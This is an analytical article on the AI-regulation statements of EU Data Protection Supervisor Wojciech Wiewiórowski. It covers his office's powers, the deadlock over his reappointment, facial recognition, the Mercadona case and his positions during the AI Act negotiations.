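# Wojciech Wiewiórowski's public statements on AI regulation

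## The Supervisor's office and the weight of his statements

Wojciech Wiewiórowski is a Polish lawyer who has been European Data Protection Supervisor since 6 December 2019. He heads an independent authority in Brussels, also called the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Its staff check how the European Union's own institutions use personal data and advise on new EU laws that would affect such data. Since 2019 Wiewiórowski has spoken and written a good deal about artificial intelligence: face recognition in public places, the EU's AI law (first as a draft, then as a statute), chatbots, and the choice of authorities to enforce the new rules. None of these statements had legal force of its own, but he could follow some of them with an order, depending on whom they concerned.

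Wiewiórowski ran Poland's data protection authority from 2010 to 2014, then moved to Brussels as Assistant Supervisor, the deputy to Giovanni Buttarelli. After Buttarelli died on 20 August 2019, Wiewiórowski stood in for him until the term ended. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2019/2071* (2019) then appointed him Supervisor for five years, ending on 5 December 2024.

### What the EDPS can and cannot do

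European data protection law consists mainly of two parallel regulations. Companies and most national public bodies must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Anyone who processes personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, needs a legal ground, such as consent or a task set by law. They may collect only what their stated purpose requires, and people can ask to see their data and sometimes to have it erased. The GDPR forbids processing biometric data used to identify someone, such as a facial template, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Organisations must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. National data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide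 turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR has no rules specifically for AI, but it applies whenever developers train an AI system on personal data or users enter such data into one.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018), or EUDPR, puts much the same duties on the EU's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies as the GDPR puts on others, and makes the EDPS responsible for enforcing them. The Court of Justice is exempt when it acts as a court. The EDPS can enter premises, demand any data it needs, and order an institution to change or stop its data processing. It can fine an institution only for disobeying an order, and even for the gravest breaches the fines are capped at €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year. These caps are tiny compared with the GDPR's, so the EDPS's power comes mostly from its orders.

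One such case concerned the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, the cloud version of Microsoft's office software. Wiewiórowski considered that use illegal and called on the Commission to suspend the resulting data flows at once, as heise online reported in *Too critical?* in January 2025. The Commission, rather than Microsoft, had to comply. The EDPS has authority over private companies only when they process data on behalf of an EU institution, and even then it can give them orders but cannot fine them. National authorities decide how an American developer may train its chatbot or whether a supermarket in Warsaw may scan its customers' faces.

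The EDPS's powers are also less consistent over police and border agencies, the EU bodies most likely to use biometric identification. The founding laws of Europol (the EU's police agency), Eurojust and the European Public Prosecutor's Office each define the EDPS's powers over their operational data differently, and the law that set up Frontex, the border agency, has no rules on this. The European Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), a June 2026 draft amendment to the EUDPR, would align these powers with those the EDPS has had over Europol since 2022 and extend its power to fine to cover operational data.

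The EDPS can advise on legislation but cannot vote on it or veto it. Under the EUDPR, the Commission must consult the EDPS on any legislative proposal that affects the protection of personal data, and the EDPS has up to eight weeks to reply in writing. This duty arises once the Commission has adopted its proposal, so the main choices are usually already in the text. Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then amend the text and vote on it.

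The EDPS has also had little success in challenging a law after the vote. When Parliament and the Council amended Europol's founding regulation in 2022, it asked the EU's General Court to annul provisions that it argued undercut a decision it had taken on 3 January that year. The action failed in September 2023. According to the summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), the General Court held that an administrative decision cannot affect a legislative act, and that the provisions in any case left Europol some discretion. On appeal, an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice without binding it, sided with the EDPS. Riehle, in *AG*, an item for the criminal law site eucrim, reports the Advocate General's view that nobody should restrict such an important function without good reason. The Court seems to have disagreed, judging by an Eunews headline that the EDPS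 "cannot challenge EU laws".

The EDPS also provides the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities coordinate how they apply the GDPR. This role gives it limited influence, because the secretariat's staff take instructions from the Board's chair when they work for the Board. Wiewiórowski is one of about thirty Board members.

### Speeches, opinions and joint opinions

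The Supervisor's speeches, blog posts and interviews bind nobody. An order under the EUDPR tells a named institution what to do, and that institution can contest it before the Court of Justice. A speech has no such addressee, so there is nothing to obey or appeal. Much of what Wiewiórowski has said about AI also concerns companies, national police forces or the people drafting laws, and he has no power to give orders to any of them.

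The Supervisor's speeches carry weight because he runs the institution, and the EDPS's staff work under his direction alone. If he condemns some use of AI in an interview, an EU agency planning that use has good reason to expect trouble, while a company has rather less to fear. For a member of the European Parliament (MEP), the same interview mostly indicates what formal advice the EDPS will give later.

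That advice usually takes the form of an opinion, which is the institution's text and sets out its legal reasoning. In a 2014 policy paper the EDPS called its opinions the most visible expression of its advisory role. The Commission has to ask for advice on its proposals, and the EDPS can also publish an opinion unprompted, addressed to the institutions or to the public. For narrower or more technical matters it issues formal comments, which are usually shorter and may cover only certain aspects of a proposal, according to the EDPS's *Formal Comments* page. Lawmakers are free to ignore both, but an opinion still counts for more than a speech, if only because the Commission asked for it and has a written answer that others can compare with the final law.

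When a proposal is particularly important to data protection, the Commission may also consult the EDPB, and the EDPS and the EDPB then write a joint opinion. In January 2026, for example, they issued one on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to simplify how the EU applies its AI law. Joint opinions are also advisory, but they carry extra weight because they show how the national authorities on the EDPB read the law, and those authorities can investigate and fine companies under the GDPR. A joint opinion is weaker evidence of Wiewiórowski's own views than a speech, because authorities from across the EU helped write it and the wording may be stricter or milder than he would have chosen.

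### The AI Act in outline

He has commented on the AI Act more than on any other law. The Act began with a White Paper in February 2020, in which the Commission set out options for regulating AI and invited comments. The Commission formally proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council then negotiated until December 2023, and the use of biometric identification in public was among the most bitterly disputed issues. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025.

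The Act is designed more like the EU's rules for lifts and toys than like the GDPR. It sets requirements that a product must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into use. These requirements depend on how much harm a given use could do, which the Commission calls a risk-based approach. The Act prohibits the practices in the highest risk category. These include social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. With some exceptions, the Act also bars the police from using live remote biometric identification in public spaces, which means matching the faces of passers-by against a database.

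High-risk systems are legal if they meet certain conditions. They include AI that screens job applicants, scores people's creditworthiness, grades students or helps officials examine asylum claims, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. In many cases the provider certifies its own compliance, but for certain systems an outside assessor, called a notified body, must do so.

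The transparency duties are lighter. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Most other AI, from spam filters to video games, faces hardly any new obligations.

General-purpose models, such as those that power ChatGPT, fit badly into such a scheme because they have no single use to grade for risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them, and the negotiators added some later. Developers must document their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report incidents. The Act presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission enforces these rules.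 National market surveillance authorities police most AI systems, and the EDPS is the market surveillance authority for systems that the EU institutions use.

The AI Act does not displace the GDPR. A company that buys a face recognition system whose AI Act paperwork is in order still needs a legal ground to process anyone's facial data, and its national data protection authority can still stop the processing. This overlap is why a data protection supervisor has so much to say about AI.

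### A second term in dispute

Wiewiórowski's mandate expired on 5 December 2024. He has stayed on without a new one under the EUDPR, which keeps the sitting Supervisor in office until a successor takes over. To fill the post, the Commission draws up a public list of at least three candidates, and Parliament and the Council appoint one of them by common accord for a five-year term, renewable once. The regulation has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between Parliament and the Council.

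Parliament and the Council could not agree on the next Supervisor. In January 2025 Parliament's civil liberties committee heard four candidates and ranked them by secret ballot. Bruno Gencarelli, a long-serving Commission official, came first with 32 votes (European Parliament, *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*). François Pellegrini, a former vice-president of the French data protection authority, had 30, Wiewiórowski 26 and Anna Pouliou 11. The member states' ambassadors preferred Wiewiórowski and put Gencarelli second (Bonini, 2025, *EU Council chooses Wiewiórowski over Gencarelli for European privacy guarantor role*). Poland held the Council's rotating presidency at the time, which made it an awkward negotiator for a Polish candidate, and the task went to the next three presidencies, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland.

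Neither side changed its position after two rounds of talks. Both bodies voted again on 7 and 8 April 2025, with the same results, according to Stieffatre in *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment*. By late August the EU Ombudsman had received two complaints about the selection. The resulting inquiry concerned only the Commission's failure to answer a complainant's letter, not the appointment itself (Euronews, 2025). In November Denmark still hoped for a deal by the end of the year, but Kroet (2025) reported in *Denmark aims to break EU privacy chief deadlock before year's end* that nobody had yet scheduled a meeting. The Commission told her outlet that the procedure has no legal deadline.

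It is hard to know whether his record lost him the committee's support. The heise online headline raised the possibility that he had been too critical, and the Microsoft 365 case made that somewhat plausible. But the ballot was secret, and 26 votes against 32 in a field of four is weak evidence of how the committee judged his record.

Wiewiórowski can legally issue the same orders and opinions as he could before his term expired. His office has not visibly slowed down either. The EDPS (2026) reported that in 2025, when his mandate had already expired, it handled more legislative consultations than in any previous year and set up a dedicated AI unit. Any harm is to his standing. A senior EDPS official said in January 2026 that the choice of Supervisor mattered for the authority's "stability and authority" (Newman, 2026). In October, Ulrich Kelber, Germany's former federal data protection commissioner,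 wrote more bluntly that situations like this damage supervisory authorities that are supposed to be independent, and that he was glad German law had limited his own time as a caretaker to six months (Kelber, 2026). Wiewiórowski's position is also awkward in a way that neither of them raised, because while he remains a candidate, his reappointment depends on Parliament and the Council, the two bodies whose AI legislation he comments on.

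Wiewiórowski's term as Supervisor ended on 5 December 2024. On 3 December 2026, the EDPS homepage still listed him in the post, and Parliament and the Council had announced no successor.

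## 2019 to 2020: facial recognition and doubts about a new AI law

Wiewiórowski was still standing in for Buttarelli when he published *Facial recognition* on the EDPS blog on 28 October 2019 (Wiewiórowski, 2019). He observed that companies and public bodies, in democracies and dictatorships alike, were adopting the technology with hardly any specific rules, and he suspected that it was a solution to a problem that did not exist.

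Most of Wiewiórowski's objections to facial recognition concern identification, which searches a whole database for a match. He called it "another level of intrusion". He objected less to verification, which compares a face with a single image, such as the photo in a passport at a border.

### The legal argument and the argument from dignity

Wiewiórowski thought the legal issues were "quite straightforward". EU law already protects biometric data, so anyone who wants to install facial recognition cameras must rely on one of the GDPR's ten exemptions. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, they must also show that any interference with a right is necessary, and the more serious the interference, the harder this is to show. He did not accept efficiency or convenience as sufficient reasons, and he asked whether there was any evidence yet that anyone needed the technology.

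Consent is the obvious exemption, but it has to be explicit, informed and free. A commuter who must cross a station full of cameras cannot refuse, so consent fails in public spaces. As Wiewiórowski acknowledged, the GDPR also lets EU and national lawmakers authorise facial recognition for reasons of substantial public interest. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's digital chief, left out this second exemption when she told reporters in February 2020 that the GDPR meant "don't use it", because nobody can get consent (The Next Web, *Automated facial recognition breaches GDPR, says EU digital chief*, 2020). Wiewiórowski's more careful argument restrains shops much more than governments, because a parliament can supply the legal ground that passers-by cannot.

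His fourth objection was that operators are not transparent about how they use the technology. Outsiders do not know who receives the data, how long they keep it or who answers for an automated decision, and many of the source images come from social media without the permission of the people in them. Finally, he argued that facial recognition has never been fully accurate, and that developers who try to perfect it want ever more sensitive data, which conflicts with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation (collect no more than the purpose requires). He added that there will "never be enough data to eliminate bias" and false matches.

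He then warned against treating facial recognition as only a privacy question. He argued that people's faces are part of their identity, which they are free to change or hide, and that when powerful companies and governments turn faces into objects to measure and categorise, they affect human dignity, even if no authoritarian state is involved. He also feared for free speech and assembly, and pointed to Hong Kong, where the authorities banned masks after protesters wore them to hide from cameras.

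The dignity argument has the advantage that it does not depend on error rates, since a flawless system measures just as many faces. Its weakness is that it also applies to the passport gate, which Wiewiórowski found unobjectionable at first sight but which measures a face too. To explain why the gate is tolerable and the street camera is not, he needs another consideration, such as whether the traveller knows about the check or whether the purpose justifies it, and this leads back to necessity.

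### Whether error can justify a ban

Taken literally, the claim that no amount of data will eliminate error is right. In June 2020 the EDPS and Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a joint paper on 14 misunderstandings about biometrics. According to the AEPD's Spanish version, *14 equívocos con relación a la identificación y autenticación biométrica*, a password is either correct or not, whereas a fingerprint might match someone at 96%. The operator has to decide how close a match must be to count. With a strict threshold the system misses more of the people it is looking for, and with a loose one it flags more innocent people. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but not to zero.

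Police officers and eyewitnesses also misidentify people, so errors alone don't justify a ban. It also matters how many errors there are and what happens to the people affected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a station camera scans 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are on a watchlist. If it wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, it flags about 100 of them every day, along with at most ten people who are on the list. If it wrongly matches one in 100,000, it flags about one innocent person a day. The first system is very hard to defend, but the second might be defensible if an officer checks each alert before acting on it. The argument from error therefore supports limits, such as a minimum accuracy and a human check, and it gets weaker as the technology improves. In *Misunderstandings in Misunderstandings on Biometrics*, a reply to the joint paper, Busch, Czajka and colleagues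 (2020) cited tests by the US standards institute NIST in which error rates had fallen significantly since 2014, even in large-scale identification.

A better version of Wiewiórowski's point is that a poor system harms the people it misidentifies and a good one requires a mass collection of faces, so neither is acceptable. But this holds only if developers cannot improve accuracy in any other way. The joint paper attributed some errors to poor sensors and lighting, which more faces in a database will not fix. Wiewiórowski also signed Opinion 4/2020, the EDPS's response to the Commission's White Paper on AI. The Opinion took a more practical line, stating that bias "can and must be measured and corrected" while a system is running (EDPS, 2020). Bias can be corrected without being eliminated, so he did not contradict himself, but this is advice for people who are going to use the technology.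 A case for a ban has to rest on dignity, the effect of surveillance on behaviour, or a lack of need.

### From doubts to a moratorium

In the 2019 post, Wiewiórowski mentioned that other jurisdictions had imposed moratoriums, but he did not demand a halt himself. He urged the EU to decide when, "if ever", a democratic society could permit facial recognition, and said it would make sense to discuss safeguards only after the EU had decided that it could.

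Wiewiórowski (2020) went further in *CPDP 2020*, his closing remarks on 24 January 2020 at a large annual data protection conference in Brussels. He counted his own authority among those echoing calls for a moratorium, "or even an outright ban", on automated facial recognition in public places. He set out his plans for the next five years under the mnemonic "RATS", because the Chinese Year of the Rat began the next day. R was for a reality check, by which he meant that regulators should stop discussing abstractions like "AI" and examine what data practices do to people, especially the most vulnerable. A was for action. He wanted regulators to start prohibiting harmful practices, and thought automated recognition in public "may well be a good place to start". T was for tools, which included legal guidance and software, such as the tools the EDPS already offered to expose web tracking. S was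 for sustainability, because he considered surveillance bad for social cohesion and, through its energy use, for the climate. The speech was light, and he did not choose between a temporary halt and a permanent one.

The Commission seemed at first to be moving towards a similar position. A leaked draft of its White Paper raised the possibility of a pause of three to five years, with exceptions for research and security, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU lawmakers are eyeing risk-based rules for AI, per leaked white paper*. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* noted that the final version of 19 February 2020 had no such pause. In another blog post two days later, Wiewiórowski wrote that identifying someone in a public place is significantly more intrusive than unlocking a phone with a face, according to the summary in DataGuidance's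 *EU*. He also wanted agreement on how to apply the GDPR's principles to AI, including how data minimisation could coexist with Big Data.

In Opinion 4/2020, issued on 29 June, the EDPS formally backed the moratorium that the Commission had dropped. It would cover automated recognition in public spaces of faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other signals. This breadth is consistent with the 2019 post, where Wiewiórowski had predicted that pressure to measure gait, emotions and brainwaves would come next. The moratorium was to last until there had been a democratic debate and the EU and its member states had proper safeguards, including a comprehensive legal framework.

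He repeated the call on 7 October 2020 to a less friendly audience, the congress of the Biometrics Institute, which promotes responsible use of the technology. In *The State of Biometrics*, Wiewiórowski (2020) said he feared that societies "still lack the full picture" of what automated recognition does to individuals and to society. That is a good reason for a pause until people know more. The dignity argument would still apply after that, so it better supports the permanent ban that the EDPS and the EDPB later sought together, as IT Pro's *EU privacy watchdogs call for facial recognition ban in public spaces* reported.

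### Necessity before accuracy: the Spanish supermarkets

The October speech also contains Wiewiórowski's clearest example. Mercadona, a Spanish supermarket chain, had installed facial recognition in 40 shops and was scanning every customer to find the few whom courts had banned. According to IT Pro's *Supermarket chain faces GDPR probe over facial recognition system*, the company said in its defence that it stored nothing about other customers and deleted the footage after 0.3 seconds. The AEPD opened an investigation within days of the launch in July 2020.

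Wiewiórowski said that the first question about a facial recognition system should be whether it is necessary and proportionate to its goal, whereas most critics start with its mistakes. "We should not use a perfect system that we do not need", he said. With a better algorithm, Mercadona would have stopped fewer customers by mistake, but it would still have scanned every face at the door, including children's. If the chain could have kept banned people out by less intrusive means, even perfect accuracy would not have justified the scanning.

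He could point to the EDPS's own practice. The office had accepted biometric systems for security in a limited number of cases at EU institutions, but it objected to using them to record staff working hours because attendance sheets or magnetic badges would do, not on grounds of accuracy.

The order also matters in practice, because the usual way to make biometrics more accurate is to collect more of them. Busch and colleagues recommended combining several characteristics, such as face and iris, to tell identical twins apart, and cited India's national ID system, which holds the faces, irises and fingerprints of nearly the whole population. Wiewiórowski accepted that combined systems could be more accurate and secure, but said they also put people's rights at greater risk. An organisation that starts with accuracy may collect far more data before anyone asks whether it needed any. This is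 the best evidence for his 2019 claim that the pursuit of accuracy leads to more collection, even if "endless" was an exaggeration.

The outcome of the AEPD's investigation was largely consistent with his reasoning. On 27 July 2021 it fined Mercadona €2.52 million, reduced from €3.15 million because the company paid voluntarily, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Spanish DPA fines supermarket chain 2520000 EUR*. By then the number of shops involved was put at 48, and Mercadona had already removed the system in May, according to Letslaw's *Mercadona sanctioned by the AEPD*. The AEPD found that none of the GDPR's exemptions for biometric data applied and that the scheme did not meet the requirements of necessity, proportionality and data minimisation. It also faulted the company's impact assessment for ignoring the risks to employees.

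Mercadona had argued that it was serving the public interest by helping to enforce court orders. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer (2022), in *Límites y garantías constitucionales frente a la identificación biométrica*, reject this because no law had given a private company that task. They also reject the idea that a scan of less than a second is too brief to count, because the system compares a customer's face with the database whether or not it finds a match. They assume that facial recognition can serve its intended purpose, but conclude that the scheme fails because less harmful means were available.

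The two lawyers nonetheless criticize the AEPD. They think that weighing fundamental rights against each other is a task for courts, and that companies sometimes pay a fine when they should contest it. Mercadona took the discount, so the fine carries less authority than a judgment would have. But a Barcelona court had already refused in February 2021 to let the company scan for convicted offenders. The AEPD has kept to its approach. In November 2025 it fined the airport operator Aena €10 million over facial recognition, again because less intrusive alternatives existed; Aena said it would appeal (TodoAlicante's *Aena to Appeal €10 Million Fine Imposed by AEPD* (2025)).

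### The biometrics industry's reply

In the October speech, Wiewiórowski recommended the "14 misunderstandings" paper to anyone who wanted to check claims about biometrics. The European Association for Biometrics had already replied to the paper point by point, announcing its reply on 4 August (EAB, 2020). The association's members include companies, governments, NGOs and academics, and most of the reply's authors worked at universities, so the label "industry" is only partly accurate.

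Busch and colleagues agreed that biometrics do not solve every problem and that cameras can capture faces at a distance without consent. They mainly objected that the paper left out existing protections. The paper had compared using one fingerprint in many systems to using one password everywhere, except that nobody can cancel a fingerprint after a breach. In response, they pointed to template protection, in which the operator stores a transformed version of the fingerprint, different for each service, and can revoke it and issue a new one. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24745, requires this, and the EDPS itself had assessed the idea favourably in 2011 after a European research project called TURBINE. They conceded that attackers can rebuild a face or fingerprint from an unprotected template, but argued that this is not possible with a template that meets the standard.

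Wiewiórowski seems to have taken this in. In his October speech he welcomed the standard and praised TURBINE and two other projects, the three that the reply had credited with developing template protection. But he doubted that designers were following the standard, which was already nine years old. He gave the example of Biostar 2, a commercial access system. In 2019 security researchers had found 28 million of its records, including fingerprints and facial recognition data, in an unprotected and mostly unencrypted database. His example shows that not all designers take the care that the reply describes.

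None of this helps much with cameras in public places. Template protection limits the damage when someone steals a database, but the operator can still identify people in the street. The reply's one argument that bears on necessity is that investigators of the terrorist attacks at Brussels airport and on Berlin's Breitscheidplatz benefited from being able to capture faces without anyone's cooperation. This is a much stronger claim of need than Mercadona's, and Wiewiórowski did not address it in the speech. It would justify at most an exception for the most serious crimes, but even that would be incompatible with a total ban.

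The authors also offered to write a joint paper. The association's chief executive, Jean Salomon, said the EDPS had endorsed the idea of working together, while the AEPD had left its online text unchanged (Biometric Update's *Misunderstandings in biometrics targeted by EAB and EU regulator collaboration*).

### Opinion 4/2020 and the White Paper

Opinion 4/2020 was mostly about whether the EU needed an AI law, a broader question than biometrics. The Commission's White Paper proposed new mandatory requirements only for high-risk applications. In principle, an application counted as high-risk only if it belonged to a high-risk sector and its use was likely to cause significant harm.

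The EDPS wrote in paragraph 24 that such extra rules appeared "unnecessary" for AI that processes personal data. The GDPR already adjusts its duties to risk through its rules on security and impact assessments. It also requires transparency and human oversight, which the White Paper had described as missing from the law in many sectors. The EDPS could not see which gaps the Commission meant to fill and asked it to specify them.

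The EDPS wanted any AI law to protect groups and society as well as individuals. If the police use predictive software and slowly turn a neighbourhood into a heavily patrolled area, they may harm the whole community without wronging any identifiable individual, and data protection law is poorly suited to that kind of harm.

If the Commission went ahead with a new AI law, the EDPS wanted a wider definition of high risk. In its view, the sector should only create a presumption that an assessment is needed, and the user of the system should then carry out an impact assessment to find out how risky the application is. The EDPS also wanted the definition to include effects on democracy, general surveillance, the environment and market power.

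More fundamentally, the EDPS objected to the structure of the scheme. It described the GDPR's approach as "layered". Everyone who processes personal data has some duties, because no processing is free of risk, and those duties increase with the risk. The White Paper seemed to take an "all or nothing" approach, in which the added duties apply only to high-risk uses.

Under the GDPR, a small online bookshop that recommends titles based on past purchases needs a legal ground for using customers' data, and must tell them what it does with the data, keep it secure and collect no more than it needs. If the shop began to infer illnesses from the medical books people bought, it would have more duties. The White Paper's scheme would give the shop no new duties, because bookselling is not a high-risk sector and a bad recommendation does no harm.

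Hospital software that ranks emergency patients by urgency would meet both of the White Paper's criteria, so it would have to satisfy requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment before use. Under the GDPR, the hospital has all the bookshop's duties and must also carry out an impact assessment. It must describe the processing, show why a less intrusive method would not work, rate each risk by likelihood and severity, and say how it will reduce those risks. If a high risk remains, it must consult its data protection authority. The EDPS worried that the two assessments might reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

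The schemes differ most in cases between the extremes. A letting agency that scores prospective tenants can keep someone from getting a home, but if housing is not on the list of high-risk sectors, the agency is treated the same as the bookshop unless the Commission makes an exception. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for automated scoring with such serious effects in any sector.

But "all or nothing" was a little unfair to the Commission. The White Paper left the GDPR in force, so the bookshop would have kept all its existing duties. The EDPS was comparing the whole of the GDPR with one set of additional rules. The criticism is strongest where the GDPR does not apply, such as to AI that uses no personal data. For that reason the EDPS asked for a few safeguards for all AI regardless of risk, including documentation, robustness and means of redress. This request is hard to reconcile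 with paragraph 24, because for personal data many of these safeguards would repeat duties that the EDPS thought sufficient.

The EDPS also wanted lawmakers to forbid some uses from the outset, at least temporarily where nobody yet understood the effects. The GDPR is poorly suited to this because, apart from its general prohibition with exemptions, it mostly leaves organisations and authorities to judge case by case. An EU-wide moratorium on recognition in public would have needed legislation, so Wiewiórowski was asking for something that required a new law in the same document in which he doubted the need for an AI law.

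In July 2023 he recalled that he had been sceptical of an AI Act. Paragraph 24 suggests that he did have doubts at the time, although he welcomed the Commission's proposal in April 2021.

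## 2021 to 2024: the call for a ban and the negotiation of the AI Act

Wiewiórowski commented on the draft AI Act on 23 April 2021, two days after the Commission proposed it. He welcomed its risk-based approach but regretted that the Commission had not taken up the calls for a moratorium on remote biometric identification in public, as Pingen reported in *EDPS Comments on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* (2021). He warned of "deep and non-democratic intrusion" into private life and spoke of a ban, whereas in 2020 he had mostly asked for a pause.

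The draft already contained a narrow ban on police use of live remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions for certain searches, threats and crimes. Police could still run the same software on recorded footage, and the draft left the GDPR to govern its use by shops and other private users.

### The joint call of June 2021

On 21 June 2021 Wiewiórowski and Andrea Jelinek, who then chaired the EDPB, called for a general ban on facial recognition in publicly accessible areas. In the press release, *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), they argued that remote biometric identification means "the end of anonymity in those places" and may call into question the essence of people's rights. The EU's Charter lets lawmakers limit most rights for a good enough reason, but they must always respect the essence of those rights. If live facial recognition destroys the essence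 of privacy, no exception for the police can be lawful, however serious the crime. They wrote only that it "may" do so, and they also appealed to precaution, so they were probably not certain.

The EDPB and the EDPS had adopted the legal reasoning three days earlier, in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). Their ban would cover the same biometric and behavioural signals as the 2020 moratorium, whoever collected them and for whatever purpose, as well as large-scale identification online. They also asked lawmakers to prohibit social scoring by companies as well as public authorities, because social media and cloud companies hold enough data to do it. They wanted to ban the use of biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, politics or sexual orientation, and the use of AI to infer emotions, except for purposes such as health and research. They would also have prohibited AI polygraphs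 and police software that predicts whether a particular person will offend. They argued that such predictions offend human dignity because a computer classifies someone's future behaviour regardless of that person's free will.

They thought the Commission had qualified its prohibitions so heavily that the list risked being "lip service" to European values. For example, the draft banned manipulative AI only if it was likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

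### The speech of March 2023

Wiewiórowski (2023) gave the fullest version of the case under his own name in *Towards the Artificial Intelligence Act*. He delivered the speech on 7 March 2023 at a conference organised by Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Act. He praised AI in medicine and environmental protection. He objected to the use of remote biometric identification in public spaces, but said the technology itself was not the problem, since people were already using it successfully.

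His main argument was that the scanning was disproportionate. To identify a few people in a public place, the operator has to process the face of everyone who passes, often without their knowledge. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, a month's search for one man would take about three million scans, nearly all of people not suspected of anything. Wiewiórowski called this mass surveillance. He thought sufficient safeguards were impossible, so he concluded that a blanket ban was the "only viable and effective solution".

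The numbers alone don't establish this. Airport staff X-ray every bag to find very few weapons, and hardly anyone thinks that disproportionate. But passengers know about the X-ray, and it doesn't reveal who they are or where they went that day. So the argument depends mostly on the claim about safeguards, which Wiewiórowski asserted but didn't defend in the speech. The joint opinion offers some support by noting that nobody had worked out how to inform passers-by or let them exercise their rights in time. Warrants also limit only whom the police may look for, and deletion rules only what they may keep, so neither reduces the number of faces they scan. He is right that no safeguard is enough if the scan itself is the harm, but warrants and deletion help a great deal if the danger lies in what the state does with a match.

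Wiewiórowski cited the Oviedo Convention to show that there was nothing eccentric about banning a use of technology. This Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine, which 29 of the Council's 46 members had ratified, bans heritable editing of the human genome. The comparison is good in one respect, because the treaty bans a use rather than the technology itself, much as he proposed. It lets doctors modify a patient's genes for treatment, as long as they do not aim to change those of the patient's descendants. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Descendants cannot consent to an edit and may be unable to undo it, whereas a city can take its cameras down. The joint opinion did call the effect on anonymity irreversible, but it didn't explain why. The treaty also binds only the countries that ratify it, while an EU regulation would bind all 27 member states whether or not they agreed.

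He wanted to prohibit social scoring, biometric categorisation and "Emotional AI" by default, along with any system that undermines human dignity in general. The last of these is more a principle than a rule, because a developer could not tell from it which products to abandon.

#### Bias tests and sensitive data

Wiewiórowski also saw a risk in draft rules meant to protect people from bias. Article 10(3) required developers of high-risk systems to use representative data, and Article 10(5) let them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, to detect and correct bias. For example, an employer checking whether its hiring software rejects gay applicants more often has to know or guess which applicants are gay. Wiewiórowski said that "perfectly unbiased systems will be awful as well". He feared that developers would collect such data for every system to pass the mandatory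 check, and that people would get used to revealing it.

He was right that fairness tests create a demand for sensitive data, but discrimination can continue unnoticed without such data, and he did not say how else a regulator should find it. The final Act still lets developers use sensitive data, but adds that they may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do, and that they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. In July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU extended the legal basis for some of this processing, a move in the direction he had warned about. The same amendment postponed many of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to know whether developers will collect as much sensitive data as he feared.

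#### Migrants and foreign police

Wiewiórowski also objected to two gaps in the draft. The Commission wanted to exempt AI already in use in the EU's large migration and border databases before a cut-off date, unless its design or purpose later changed significantly. He thought the safeguards should protect migrants from outside the EU "equally (and immediately)", because the state has even more power over the individual in migration and policing than elsewhere. The draft also excluded AI that foreign authorities and international organisations use when they cooperate with European police. He thought a European force could evade its duties by relying on a foreign partner's system. For example, it could send a photograph abroad and receive a name produced by software that would not meet the Act's requirements.

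### The case for police exceptions

The Commission's exceptions covered cases such as a missing child, a terrorist threat or a suspect in a serious crime, according to an AFP report carried by Space Daily in June 2021. Facial recognition could help find a kidnapped child in a large station, where officers with a photograph can watch only a few exits but software can check every face on every camera. The other travellers lose very little if the system deletes their data at once. Governments also cited violent crime at home. When Sweden proposed live facial recognition in March 2025, its justice minister, Gunnar Strömmer, argued that to tackle gangs "the police must have access to effective tools", according to Protothema's *The Swedish government is promoting a bill* (2025).

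The joint opinion contains the most detailed answer that Wiewiórowski signed. In it, the EDPB and the EDPS argued that the intrusion does not necessarily depend on the purpose, because a passer-by loses the same anonymity whether the police or a private security firm is watching. Nor does it always depend on how quickly people are identified. If the police identify demonstrators from recordings a week after a protest, people may well stay away from the next one. The two bodies also predicted that the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify continuous use. According to Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*, EDPS official Xabier Lareo similarly said that even limited exemptions "still imply mass surveillance".

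The prediction about continuous use is the most persuasive of these points. A city that wants to find a kidnapped child within minutes must have the cameras and software ready beforehand, and a big city always has somebody wanted for murder. How often the police use the system depends on how strictly judges limit each permit. The argument about purpose is less convincing. Proportionality also depends on what a scan might achieve, even if all scans are equally intrusive, and saving a child matters more than catching a shoplifter. Neither the speech nor the joint opinion addresses the missing-child case directly. Defenders of a total ban have to accept that the police will sometimes fail to find a victim whom the cameras would have found.

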